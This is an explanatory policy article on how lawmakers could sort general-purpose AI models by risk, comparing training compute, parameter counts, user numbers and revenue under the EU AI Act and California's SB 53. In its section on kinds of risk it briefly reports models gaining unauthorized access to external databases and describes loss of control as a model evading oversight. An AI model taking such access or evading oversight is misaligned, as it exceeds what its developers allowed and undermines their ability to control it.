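# How to classify AI models by risk: benchmarks, parameter counts, user numbers and revenue compared

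## What must a measure do to sort AI models by risk?

Classifying AI models by risk means deciding which models should bring stricter legal duties for their developers. The models in question are general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. One company trains such a model on a very large amount of data, and many others then build it into their products. Most of these models cause little concern, but lawmakers worry that the few most capable ones might help someone build a weapon, break into computer systems on their own, or introduce the same mistake into thousands of products at once. The European Union has special rules for these most capable models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws with a similar aim in California, New York and Illinois.

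Rules that apply to only a few AI models need a measurable threshold to determine which models they cover. Most lawmakers have so far chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They could also count a model's parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts, or use its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Other options are to test the model for particular dangerous abilities, count its users, or look at its developer's revenue or spending.

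### Why draw a line at all

Putting the same duties on everyone would be costly, because testing a model properly takes specialists, time and money that a startup or a university lab may not have. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, starts from proportionality, the idea that duties should match the risk and that the people who bear them should be able to comply. Older American laws set thresholds for the same reason. Businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties, while banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra oversight from the Federal Reserve.

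A legislature could also regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. The EU does some of this, with separate rules for AI in areas such as education and credit scoring. But Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* points out that a general-purpose model may be risky before anyone knows how it will be used.

The minimum driving age shows how a legal cutoff works and how it goes wrong. The state cannot observe in advance who will drive safely, so it uses age as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the law cares about. The chosen value, say 18, is the threshold. It is overinclusive because it keeps careful 16-year-olds off the road, and underinclusive because it lets reckless 40-year-olds on. Moving it to 16 or 21 reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the state needs a better proxy, such as the driving test, but that takes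 an examiner, a car and part of a day for every candidate.

A threshold is overinclusive if it catches models that pose little risk and underinclusive if it misses models that pose a lot. Even an excellent proxy for risk will inevitably cause some errors because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, risk mostly varies smoothly, while a threshold divides models into two groups. Models just below the threshold are therefore treated differently from those just above it, even though they are hardly safer.

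### Two legal categories

The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose AI models as having "systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short) if they have "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure this directly, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training compute). That threshold dates from 2023, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months. The Commission can also designate a model as systemic-risk using other criteria, including its parameter count and number of users.

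A company whose model crosses the EU threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

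California's law, SB 53, classifies companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains or starts to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

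Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. A company with $400 million in revenue could train the same model without having to produce any of these additional documents.

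### What the line is for

A threshold can decide who gets a closer look, or it can decide what protections a model needs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, build their whole argument on keeping these jobs apart. They call a cheap first test an initial filter. It picks out models that deserve scrutiny, and the scrutiny then settles which safeguards to require. Their rule of thumb is that a crude proxy should trigger only cheap and reversible duties, while a measure that tracks risk closely can justify expensive ones. American environmental regulators already work like this: they check whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration, and only then begin a full risk assessment. (So do driving authorities, with the birthday first and the examiner second.)

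If a filter wrongly catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork, but if it misses a dangerous one, possibly nobody examines that model. So a filter should lean towards overinclusion, at least while the duties it triggers are light. The choice is harder for a test that sets safeguards, because needlessly restricting a useful model also does harm.

SB 53 uses compute and revenue to determine which companies must have a risk plan, but not how well protected a given model must be. In the plan, each company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches them.

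It also matters whether a test measures the model or the company. The EU's compute presumption applies to a model, whoever made it. California's SB 53 combines a compute test for the model with a revenue test for the company. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against relying on general facts about companies, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models, while a huge firm in another industry may only be trying AI out. SB 53 avoids covering that kind of huge firm by applying its revenue test only to companies that have already met the compute threshold, but a small firm with a powerful model is still exempt from the heavier duties.

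### Six tests for a measure

Heim and Koessler list six features that make training compute useful to a regulator, and the same list works equally well for judging the alternatives to compute.

A measure should track risk, so that models that score higher are generally more dangerous. It should be easy to calculate, ideally as a single number that different people would calculate in the same way. It should be hard to circumvent, meaning that a developer cannot lower the number without making the model less capable. It should be available before release, and preferably before training, so that duties can apply in time to prevent harm. Outsiders should be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. It should also track cost, so that the burden falls on developers with money rather than small ones.

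Bommasani and colleagues give a reason why outside checking matters. Under an earlier AI rule in New York, companies judged for themselves whether the rule covered them. When a company showed no sign of complying, outsiders could not tell whether it was breaking the rule or fell outside it. A rule like that may fail to have its intended effect.

Several of the six already appear in law. Each year, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to revise SB 53's definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can know its status before training or release, how simple the determination is, and whether others can verify it. The list omits circumvention, which is strange given how easily developers could circumvent some of the candidate measures.

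No measure passes all six, mainly because measures closer to actual harm become available later and are harder to determine precisely. Harm itself would be the perfect guide to risk, but nobody can count it until it has happened. A developer can estimate training compute from the plan for the training run, whereas test results require a trained model and a user count requires customers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law can hardly require a developer to handle training data carefully if the developer learns only after release that the law applies to it.

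A measure that is easy to take also tends to be easier to game. A short standard test is easy to run and to compare across models, but for the same reasons a developer can work out how to make its model score badly without losing the underlying skill. Longer, less predictable testing by experts is harder to fool, but two teams of experts may disagree about the result. Outsiders also find it harder to check a model's abilities than the computing power it used. A company that rents out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without learning anything about the model's design, while confirming a claim about abilities may require access to the model and the expertise to test it.

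Cost-tracking concerns who can afford the duties, while the other five requirements concern whether a regulator can find the dangerous models. These aims don't conflict as long as dangerous models are expensive to build. Once a small company can build one cheaply, a measure that spares small companies will miss that risk. California's legislators anticipated this in the opening findings of SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

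### Four things a measure can describe

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds by whether they describe the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself, or its impact once people use it. They give a precedent from outside AI for each type. The measures discussed here fit into their scheme as follows.

| What it describes | Measures | When the value is first available | Precedent outside AI |
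|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Revenue; company-wide spending | Before training | US employers with at most 10 staff are exempt from some injury records |
| The cost of the model | Training compute; money spent on training | As an estimate, before training | US plants need a permit if they can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
| The model | Parameter count; benchmark scores; tests for dangerous abilities | Parameter count before training, test results after it | US children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
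| Its impact | Number of users | After release | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra scrutiny |

Two of the measures don't fit neatly into one category. Spending belongs with the developer if it means a company's whole budget, and with cost if it means the bill for one training run. The parameter count describes the model, but developers choose it before training and it largely determines the training cost, so in practice it is closer to a measure of cost than to a test result.

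Bommasani and colleagues would by default pick the group of measures that fits the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect startups can use headcount or revenue. One that fears misuse of particular abilities should use tests of those abilities, and one that fears disruption from very wide adoption should look at impact. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that the legislature has one purpose.

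### Three kinds of risk

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This definition covers different dangers, and a measure that tracks one of them well may barely track another.

The first risk is misuse of a dangerous ability, such as a model giving a would-be attacker expert help with a biological weapon. This risk depends on whether the model has the ability and whether the wrong person can get access to it. A large user base makes misuse more likely, as Heim and Koessler say, but a single user can be enough to cause harm.

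Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of its developer or user, or evades their oversight. It can happen inside the company before release, which is why SB 53 covers large developers' internal use of their models. A user count would therefore not help spot such a model early. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is putting SB 53 into practice, reports that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to external databases.

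A model's reach, the number of people who interact with it directly, matters a great deal when wide use multiplies small harms. Suppose a model is slightly unfair when it screens job applicants. One unfair rejection is a minor event on the scale of these laws, but the same bias across millions of applications is not. The type of use also matters a great deal, because a mistake in hiring does more harm than a mistake in a poem. Capability is an ambiguous guide to risk, because people rely more on a better model, which raises the stakes when it fails, but a better model may also fail less often. Heim and Koessler think it impossible to say at present which effect is larger.

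The two laws cover different risks. In California, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Harm that builds up slowly over millions of ordinary conversations falls outside that definition, however large the total. The EU's Act covers a much wider range. *Recital 110* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's preamble, counts discriminatory content and damage to democratic processes among the systemic risks, and treats those risks as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A count of users therefore clearly belongs among the EU's criteria but would add little to California's.

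## Why did lawmakers start with training compute, and what does it miss?

Training a language model means feeding it text in small pieces and adjusting its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next piece. Each piece, a word or part of a word, is a token. One token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. So for a standard language model,

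training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. That is almost four times the EU's threshold and a bit over a third of California's. (Some models use only part of their parameters on each token, and then only that part goes into the formula.)

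A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware it used. Heim and Koessler use Nvidia's A100 chip as an example. It performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week, so a thousand of them at full speed would need about a year to reach 10^25. In practice, chips spend much of their time below full speed, so the developer also needs to know how much of their capacity was used. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers report both estimates, since a large gap between them suggests that something is wrong. The paper is one of six studies that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, released in October 2025 to help put the AI Act into practice.

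The EU's 10^25 threshold is in force. The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same number, although Governor Newsom, when he vetoed the earlier bill, had questioned whether a threshold should be based on computation rather than a model's actual risks.

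### The case for compute

The main argument for compute is that it correlates with performance. As training compute rises, a model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Ability at real tasks also improves, but less smoothly. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Its smaller versions could barely add or subtract, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

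Epoch AI has a rough measure of how closely training compute tracks benchmark scores. Many developers keep their compute secret, so the group sometimes estimates it from their models' scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is decent given that the EU and California thresholds are a factor of ten apart. But the error can be larger when a developer is unusually efficient. For DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

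Developers can also estimate training compute early. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will cross the threshold. A regulator can then ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model. Training cost also rises with compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips cost about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26.

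Checks through cloud companies are less certain. These companies bill by the chip-hour, so they hold the records, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act lets a regulator demand them. If a developer trains a model in its own data centres, no cloud company holds the records. The public mostly has to rely on estimates. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP but rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision.

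Defenders also argue that dropping compute would hurt start-ups. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the news site Transformer in autumn 2024, says that if the law classified models by their dangerous abilities instead, every developer would have to test every new model for them, which only the largest companies could easily afford. Most of those thousands of tests would also be on models that nobody expected to be dangerous. This is a good argument against using danger tests as the first filter. It is weaker against cheaper filters, such as a user count, although Transformer objects that users can be counted only after release.

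### Does more compute mean more risk?

The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who in 2024 headed the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models. In an essay that year, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), Cohere's primer for policymakers, makes two objections. The first is that more compute does not always make a model more capable, because better data and training methods matter too. The primer also argues that a more capable model is not always riskier, because risk depends partly on what people use it for. It compares compute to wattage, which reveals little about danger unless you know whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

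Heim and Koessler concede most of this. They call compute a "very crude proxy" because it correlates only loosely with prediction errors, prediction errors with abilities, and abilities with risk. But they argue that an initial filter can be crude, and that rules on particular uses should deal with problems like biased hiring. Cohere accepted that compute could remain one measure among several. The remaining disagreement is mostly about priorities. Cohere feared that compute rules would pull safety staff away from present harms such as bias and misinformation.

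Cohere also objected in July 2024 that few existing models reached the thresholds. That objection no longer holds, at least for the EU's threshold, which too many models now reach.

### Better algorithms

Pistillo and colleagues cite research that better algorithms halve the training compute needed for a given ability about every nine months. If that rate has held since the EU settled on its threshold in December 2023, a developer could now match a model that was exactly at the threshold then with about a sixteenth of the compute, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

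Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued against compute thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in April 2024. Banks face stricter rules as they grow, but they generally want to grow. AI developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to cut it.

Heim and Koessler reply that developers can't stay under the threshold without giving up some capability. With a given set of algorithms, less compute produces a worse model, and better algorithms arrive gradually. Erben and colleagues add that the industry has tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models. Events since 2024 support them in the case of the biggest developers. At the end of 2024, no known model had passed 10^26 FLOP. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

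Some of the critics' examples are also weaker than they seem. Cohere pointed out that Meta's Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. But Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the formula, Llama-3 8B took about a fifth of Falcon's compute, which is a real gain but much smaller than the gap in parameters suggests. Both models are also below the 10^25 threshold.

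Ball's stronger point is that if lawmakers raise the threshold along with the largest models, smaller developers will soon reach the same abilities while staying below it, but if lawmakers leave it where it is, it will eventually cover much of the industry. The defenders' answer depends on what the threshold is for. Watching the largest training runs makes sense if the aim is to notice a dangerous ability when it first appears, and Pistillo and colleagues hope the early warning leaves time to build defences before the ability spreads. But a compute threshold fails if it is meant to cover every model that has the ability, a problem Transformer openly set aside.

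### Distillation

Distillation means training a small model on a larger model's output. In a short training run, the small model picks up some of what the larger one learned in a long run. The formula includes only the short run in the small model's training compute.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that distillation can reduce training compute by up to about tenfold. One of their examples is Orca, which a team of six trained with the help of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The tenfold figure is uncertain because they infer it largely from how much smaller student models are than their teachers. In one experiment they plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

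Pistillo and Villalobos also describe how a company could exploit this by training a teacher above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling only the student. In California, a teacher above 10^26 would still make the company a frontier developer, though the student might escape the transparency report. The approach seems more likely to work in the EU, where the compute test applies to each model. The AI Act's preamble counts computing used to generate synthetic data, which arguably includes a teacher's answers, but they found no rule on reusing a model in this way.

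The proposed fix is to cover any student model whose teacher model is above the threshold, or to lower the threshold tenfold for student models. Either rule would be hard to enforce if the teacher belonged to another company and the student's developer didn't disclose using it.

### Computing power spent on answers

A model can also do better without more training compute by working longer on each question. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or try many times and keep the best attempt.

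Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing power to produce an answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below both thresholds, might then perform like one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more computing power per answer can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. These rough estimates predate most of today's reasoning models.

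Cost limits misuse less than it limits ordinary commercial use. A company with millions of users can't spend a thousand times more on every reply, but an attacker may need only one good answer.

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, the worry that training compute misses the computing a model does while answering was still fairly new, and Transformer suggested that lawmakers could simply count that too. Two years later, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach all leave it out. Adding it would be awkward because the amount depends on how people use a model after release. Developers would no longer know the total in advance, which is one of the main advantages of using compute.

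### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Developers usually train a model in stages. They first pre-train it on a huge body of text, which takes most of the compute in older models. They then fine-tune it on a smaller, selected dataset and often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of, while thousands of outside developers were fine-tuning models of their own. The advice was reasonable then, but reinforcement learning has since come to use much more compute. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. Counting only pre-training would miss about half of the compute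 used to train such a model.

Both laws already go further than Heim and Koessler advised. The EU counts activities meant to improve a model's abilities before release, and SB 53 expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As a compromise, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting later training only once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. The number comes from a scaling law, under which 14.4% more compute cuts prediction errors by 2%, about the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably detect. The cutoff would spare people who make small changes to an existing model. But reinforcement learning trains models to succeed at tasks rather than to predict text, so a cutoff based on prediction errors may not suit it.

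Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to count, because a model may produce many attempts, only some of which change its parameters. Erben and colleagues would count all computing that contributes directly to those changes. A developer near the threshold would have an incentive to interpret "directly" narrowly to stay below it.

### Specialised models

A model that designs proteins or searches for new drugs can be dangerous with very little compute. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none.

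The American order had a separate threshold for this, 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which ended with the rest of the order. The threshold would have been hard to apply. Cohere warned that developers could keep the share of biological data just low enough to avoid it, and Pistillo and colleagues note that outsiders would struggle to verify the share. The EU's systemic-risk rules and SB 53 cover only general-purpose models, so a narrow biology model would fall outside both however low their compute thresholds were set.

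### How many models will cross

A fixed threshold catches more models every year because training runs keep growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many. They projected the world's total computing power for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023. The table compares their forecast with two earlier counts, one by Pistillo and Villalobos for the end of 2024 and one by Epoch AI for mid-2025.

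| Threshold | Known models, end of 2024 | Known models, mid-2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 20 | 33, with 22 more possible | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | None | 2, one of them a speculative estimate | 81 (45 to 148) |

Epoch AI's list is the latest full count available, and although it is now more than a year old, it fits the forecast fairly well. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP grew by about 13 in half a year. At that pace, the total would reach roughly 125 by the end of 2028, which is inside the forecast's interval, and Kumar and Manning expect the pace to increase.

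The number of models the law covers could be higher or lower than the forecast. Some of these models may never be sold in the EU, while companies that heavily modify someone else's model might also come under the rules. The forecast also relies on a database of notable models, which leaves out many obscure ones.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a similar forecast for the higher threshold, with about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across scenarios) and over 200 by 2030. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they used separate data.

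These numbers matter because somebody has to examine the models. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In 2025 they recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. On Epoch AI's median forecast, the number of models above 10^26 would pass 20 during 2026, so that threshold would soon need raising too.

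## Does a model's parameter count show how risky it is?

The compute formula multiplies a model's parameter count by the amount of text it was trained on. A law could use the parameter count alone, and several legal texts mention it.

A developer sets a model's parameter count when designing it, before training begins. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it, outsiders can check the count by adding up the parameters in the files. Heim and Koessler rate parameter count as highly as training compute for ease of measurement and outside checking, but they rate its correlation with risk lower, at "low to medium", and think it is easier to manipulate.

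Even the parameter count itself can be disputed. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* counts 753,329,940,480 parameters in the files of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, while Z.ai's headline figure for the same family is 744 billion. A gap of about 1% matters only for a model near the threshold, but a statute would still have to define what to count.

### How size came apart from ability

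Size used to be a decent guide. Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, give the standard scaling law for a model's errors in predicting text:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the error that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. More parameters shrink the second term, and more training tokens shrink the third. Around 2020 the best-known language models differed much more in size than in the amount of training text, so ranking them by N came close to ranking them by ability.

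In 2022 DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the best balance between model size and training text for a given compute budget. The experiment, known as Chinchilla, suggested that the large models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. Developers have since gone far past the recommended amount of text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. An August 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that training text per parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, counting only the parameters used for each token. Recent models had 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, which is how Llama-3 8B could beat Falcon 180B.

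Later training further weakens the link between parameter count and risk. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so they are the same size. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 tasks in exploiting software flaws. With a six-hour limit per task, GLM-5.2 completed 39 and GLM-5.3 completed 130. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI with almost four times as many parameters, completed 70.

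A parameter threshold would have treated GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 identically. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, however, Z.ai considered the change serious enough to test GLM-5.3 for safety before releasing its parameters. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. The model turned security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

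Tan and colleagues argue that beyond some size, models get worse at security tasks, because a larger model tends to interpret odd input as what was probably meant and so misses signs of an attack. The evidence for this is thin. Their main chart compares twelve models that differ in much besides size, and their better-controlled experiment measures distances between a model's internal representations, not success at a task. The evidence also concerns spotting attacks, while lawmakers mostly worry about models that carry them out.

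### Total and active parameters

Many large models now use a design called mixture of experts. The model contains many blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Such a model has two parameter counts, its total parameters and its active parameters, which are the ones used to process any one token.

Kimi K3 is one of the leading open-weight models of 2026. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. The router chooses 16 experts out of 896, according to SemiAnalysis. Suppose a law set its threshold at 200 billion parameters:

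| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Covered by total? | Covered by active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | 753 billion | 40 billion | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2,800 billion | 104 billion | Yes | No |

If the law counted active parameters, it would cover only the oldest and weakest of the three models. Counting total parameters would bring in all three, but would make Kimi K3 look nearly four times as risky as GLM-5.3. However, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the two effectively tie on a combined index of benchmarks.

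The number of active parameters determines how much computing each token takes, and so most of the cost of training and running the model. The total number determines how much memory the model needs, and is a better predictor than active parameters of how many facts it can recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for active parameters.

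A developer could exploit either definition. If the law counted active parameters, the developer could divide the same total among more experts and use fewer of them at a time. If the law counted total parameters, the developer could build a smaller model that uses a larger share of its parameters on each token. Neither change would necessarily make the model less capable, and this is much of the reason Heim and Koessler don't trust parameter counts.

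### Shrinking a finished model

A developer can also reduce the count after training by pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little to the output. Heim and Koessler point out that ability and risk need not fall as a result. However, *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared some models with their pruned or distilled versions and found that most of the smaller versions had less ability for their size than the originals. A company that pruned a model to get under a threshold would probably lose some ability, but less than a regulator would infer from the drop in parameters.

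Distillation can produce a strong small model. DeepSeek used it to give an 8-billion-parameter model some of the reasoning ability of its much larger R1. According to figures Epoch AI collected, the small model scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions on which random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4 scored 31% in 2023.

Reducing numerical precision shrinks a model's files without changing its parameter count. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory by three quarters. Kimi K3 uses a 4-bit format, so its 2.8 trillion parameters need roughly 1.4 terabytes, compared with 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. Both versions would fall on the same side of any parameter threshold, even though the 4-bit version runs on much cheaper hardware.

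### How fast the necessary size falls

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how quickly developers learn to get the same performance from fewer parameters. They trained a series of small reference models, none larger than about 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted curves that predict benchmark performance from size. They then used the curves to estimate how large a reference model would need to be to match a given model. A model's "capability density" is that estimated size divided by its actual size. A 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

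Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest density, or capability per parameter, doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched Mistral-7B about four months after its release, with 35% of the parameters. The version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that pace, a developer could match a model's performance a year later with about an eleventh of the parameters, so a fixed parameter threshold would quickly go out of date.

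The true pace is probably slower, because the reference curve has to stretch from very small models to much larger ones, and the benchmarks are old, public and easy to train for. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the prices of running open models to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Price is only loosely comparable to size, but even a threefold yearly gain would undermine a fixed threshold within a few years.

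Knowledge of facts seems to be an exception. A model can learn to reason better, but it can't work out the founding year of an obscure university, so it has to store that fact. Li found no detectable improvement over time in how many such facts open models of a given size could recall. Two critics, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran the analysis several ways and the result held up. They objected only to Li's claim that the result refutes the densing law, which isn't about obscure facts.

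A model's size may still matter for dangers that depend on rare knowledge. But legislatures should not base a rule on that, since a small model with a search tool can look up much of the information it lacks.

### Parameters in the law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that, among other conditions, "contains at least tens of billions of parameters". The definition didn't specify whether to count total or active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, would meet the condition only if total parameters counted. The parameter count had little practical effect, because the definition also required high performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk, and the order's interim reporting rule used compute instead.

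The EU's AI Act mentions the number of parameters in describing both of its categories of general-purpose model. Recital 98, in the preamble, treats models with "at least a billion of parameters" and a large amount of training data as general enough for the lower category. The higher category is for models with systemic risk. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission can use to designate these models, and includes the number of parameters as point (a), but sets no value for it.

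The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) identify general-purpose models by two conditions instead of a threshold of a billion parameters. The conditions are more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission uses compute because it combines parameters and training data in one number, so the law needs only one threshold. The type of output matters because a large model might only forecast the weather or play chess. The test is only indicative, and a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its developer used.

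The Commission's guidelines list eight models with around a billion parameters to justify the compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The largest has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, the least of the eight. The smallest has 600 million and took 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer used about eleven times as much text. A one-billion-parameter rule would include the larger model and exclude the smaller one, while the compute threshold does the opposite. The list gives no test scores, so it doesn't show which measure is right. The compute threshold still indirectly reflects parameter count, since the Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as the compute typically used to train a billion-parameter model.

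A distilled model can look small on compute as well as parameter count, because the guidelines let a developer leave out the compute used to train the parent model. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, proposed testing generality directly in four areas, including comprehension and logical reasoning. The Commission says it may take benchmarks into account in future.

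### Could a duty to report fix the secrecy?

The leading American companies no longer publish parameter counts for their main models, and outsiders can estimate them only roughly. One approach estimates a model's size from its speed and price, with an error of a factor of two or more. Li instead fits a line relating size to factual recall scores for 93 open models of known size, then uses it to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

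An early version of that paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, which made small models look better than they were, and that 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They don't trust their own figure either, and see the gap between the two estimates as a sign of how fragile the method is. Li now gives a range of about threefold in either direction. If a law set a threshold of 3 trillion parameters, nobody outside OpenAI could say whether GPT-5.5 was above it.

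A duty to report parameter counts would fix this part of the problem quite easily, because the developer knows the exact number and a regulator could keep it confidential. In the EU, most providers must already record it in technical documentation that the AI Office can request, and the guidelines advise companies to include it when they argue that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk. A useful report would give total and active parameters separately, along with the numerical precision, but parameter count would still be only weakly linked to risk.

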